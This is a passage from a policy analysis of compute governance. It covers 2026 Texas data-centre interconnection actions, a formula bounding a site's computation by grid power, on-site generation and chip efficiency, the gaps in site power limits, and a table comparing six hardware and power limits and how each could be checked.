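The state also showed in 2026 that it could delay new connections. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of Batch Zero. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Requests in the queue totalled 474 gigawatts (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The commission adopted its general connection standards on 18 September, after dropping a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and extending some deadlines. By mid-November, state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre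 permits, which are separate from permission to connect to the grid (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

### What a limit on a site's watts misses

The most computation a site can do depends on more than its grid connection:

peak rate ≤ (*G* + *S*) × *e*

Here *G* is the most power the site may take from the grid, *S* is the power it generates itself, and *e* is the efficiency of its equipment in FLOP per joule. A site with a 100-megawatt grid limit, no generation of its own and the H100's efficiency of about 10¹² FLOP per joule can reach at most 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is the higher of the two rate limits in the treaty proposals.

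A grid limit restricts only *G*, and each generation of chips is more efficient. By Meta's planning figures, a 150-megawatt site could run about 150,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s. Each GB200 does 2.4 times the work of an H100, so the GB200s would do the work of about 206,000 H100s. A regulator that wanted to hold computation steady would have to lower the site's power limit as the owner replaced the chips.

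On-site generation adds to *S*. The wider development around the Texas wind farm includes 933 megawatts of gas turbines that will not connect to the grid. They could power more than 900,000 H100s, and a cap on the grid connection would not restrict that power. A regulator would have to meter the generators too, or limit their fuel.

The formula also applies to each site separately. Two data centres of 70 megawatts each would both fall below Senate Bill 6's threshold. The law makes large customers disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but only if approval of one would lead them to change, delay or withdraw the other. That requirement covers speculative duplicates but not a developer that intends to build both sites. An AI regulator would need to count a developer's sites together, as the new US export rule on remote access does for chips in data centres that operate as one.

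Even at a single site, the owner decides what to switch off, so a developer that had to cut its power by 30 per cent could stop serving some customers and keep its training run at full speed. Between rival countries, each government could also quietly raise a limit, because it has authority over its own electricity network, so the other side would want its own sealed meters at the site.

### Six limits compared

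| Limit | What it binds | Who can change it | How outsiders could check it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power setting | Watts per chip | The owner's administrator | Chip readings, which pass through the owner's software | Yes |
| Power ceiling | Highest watts per chip | The vendor, through signed firmware | Attestation of the firmware, if the vendor published the ceiling for each version | Yes, but not as a limit on training |
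| Licence or off-switch | Whether a chip runs at useful speed, and for how long | Whoever issues the licences | The chip checks each licence; inspectors look for tampering | Not for governing accelerators |
| FLOP counter | Total operations in a training run | The parties whose approval the guarantee processor requires | Signed records and inspection of the enclosure | Ordinary counters exist; tamper-resistant ones do not |
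| Networking limit | Number of chips that can exchange data quickly | Whoever authorises the set | Bandwidth tests and inspection | Not as a fixed set |
| Site limit | Total watts from the grid at one site | The electricity company, grid operator or regulator | Meters at the grid connection | Yes, for running the grid |
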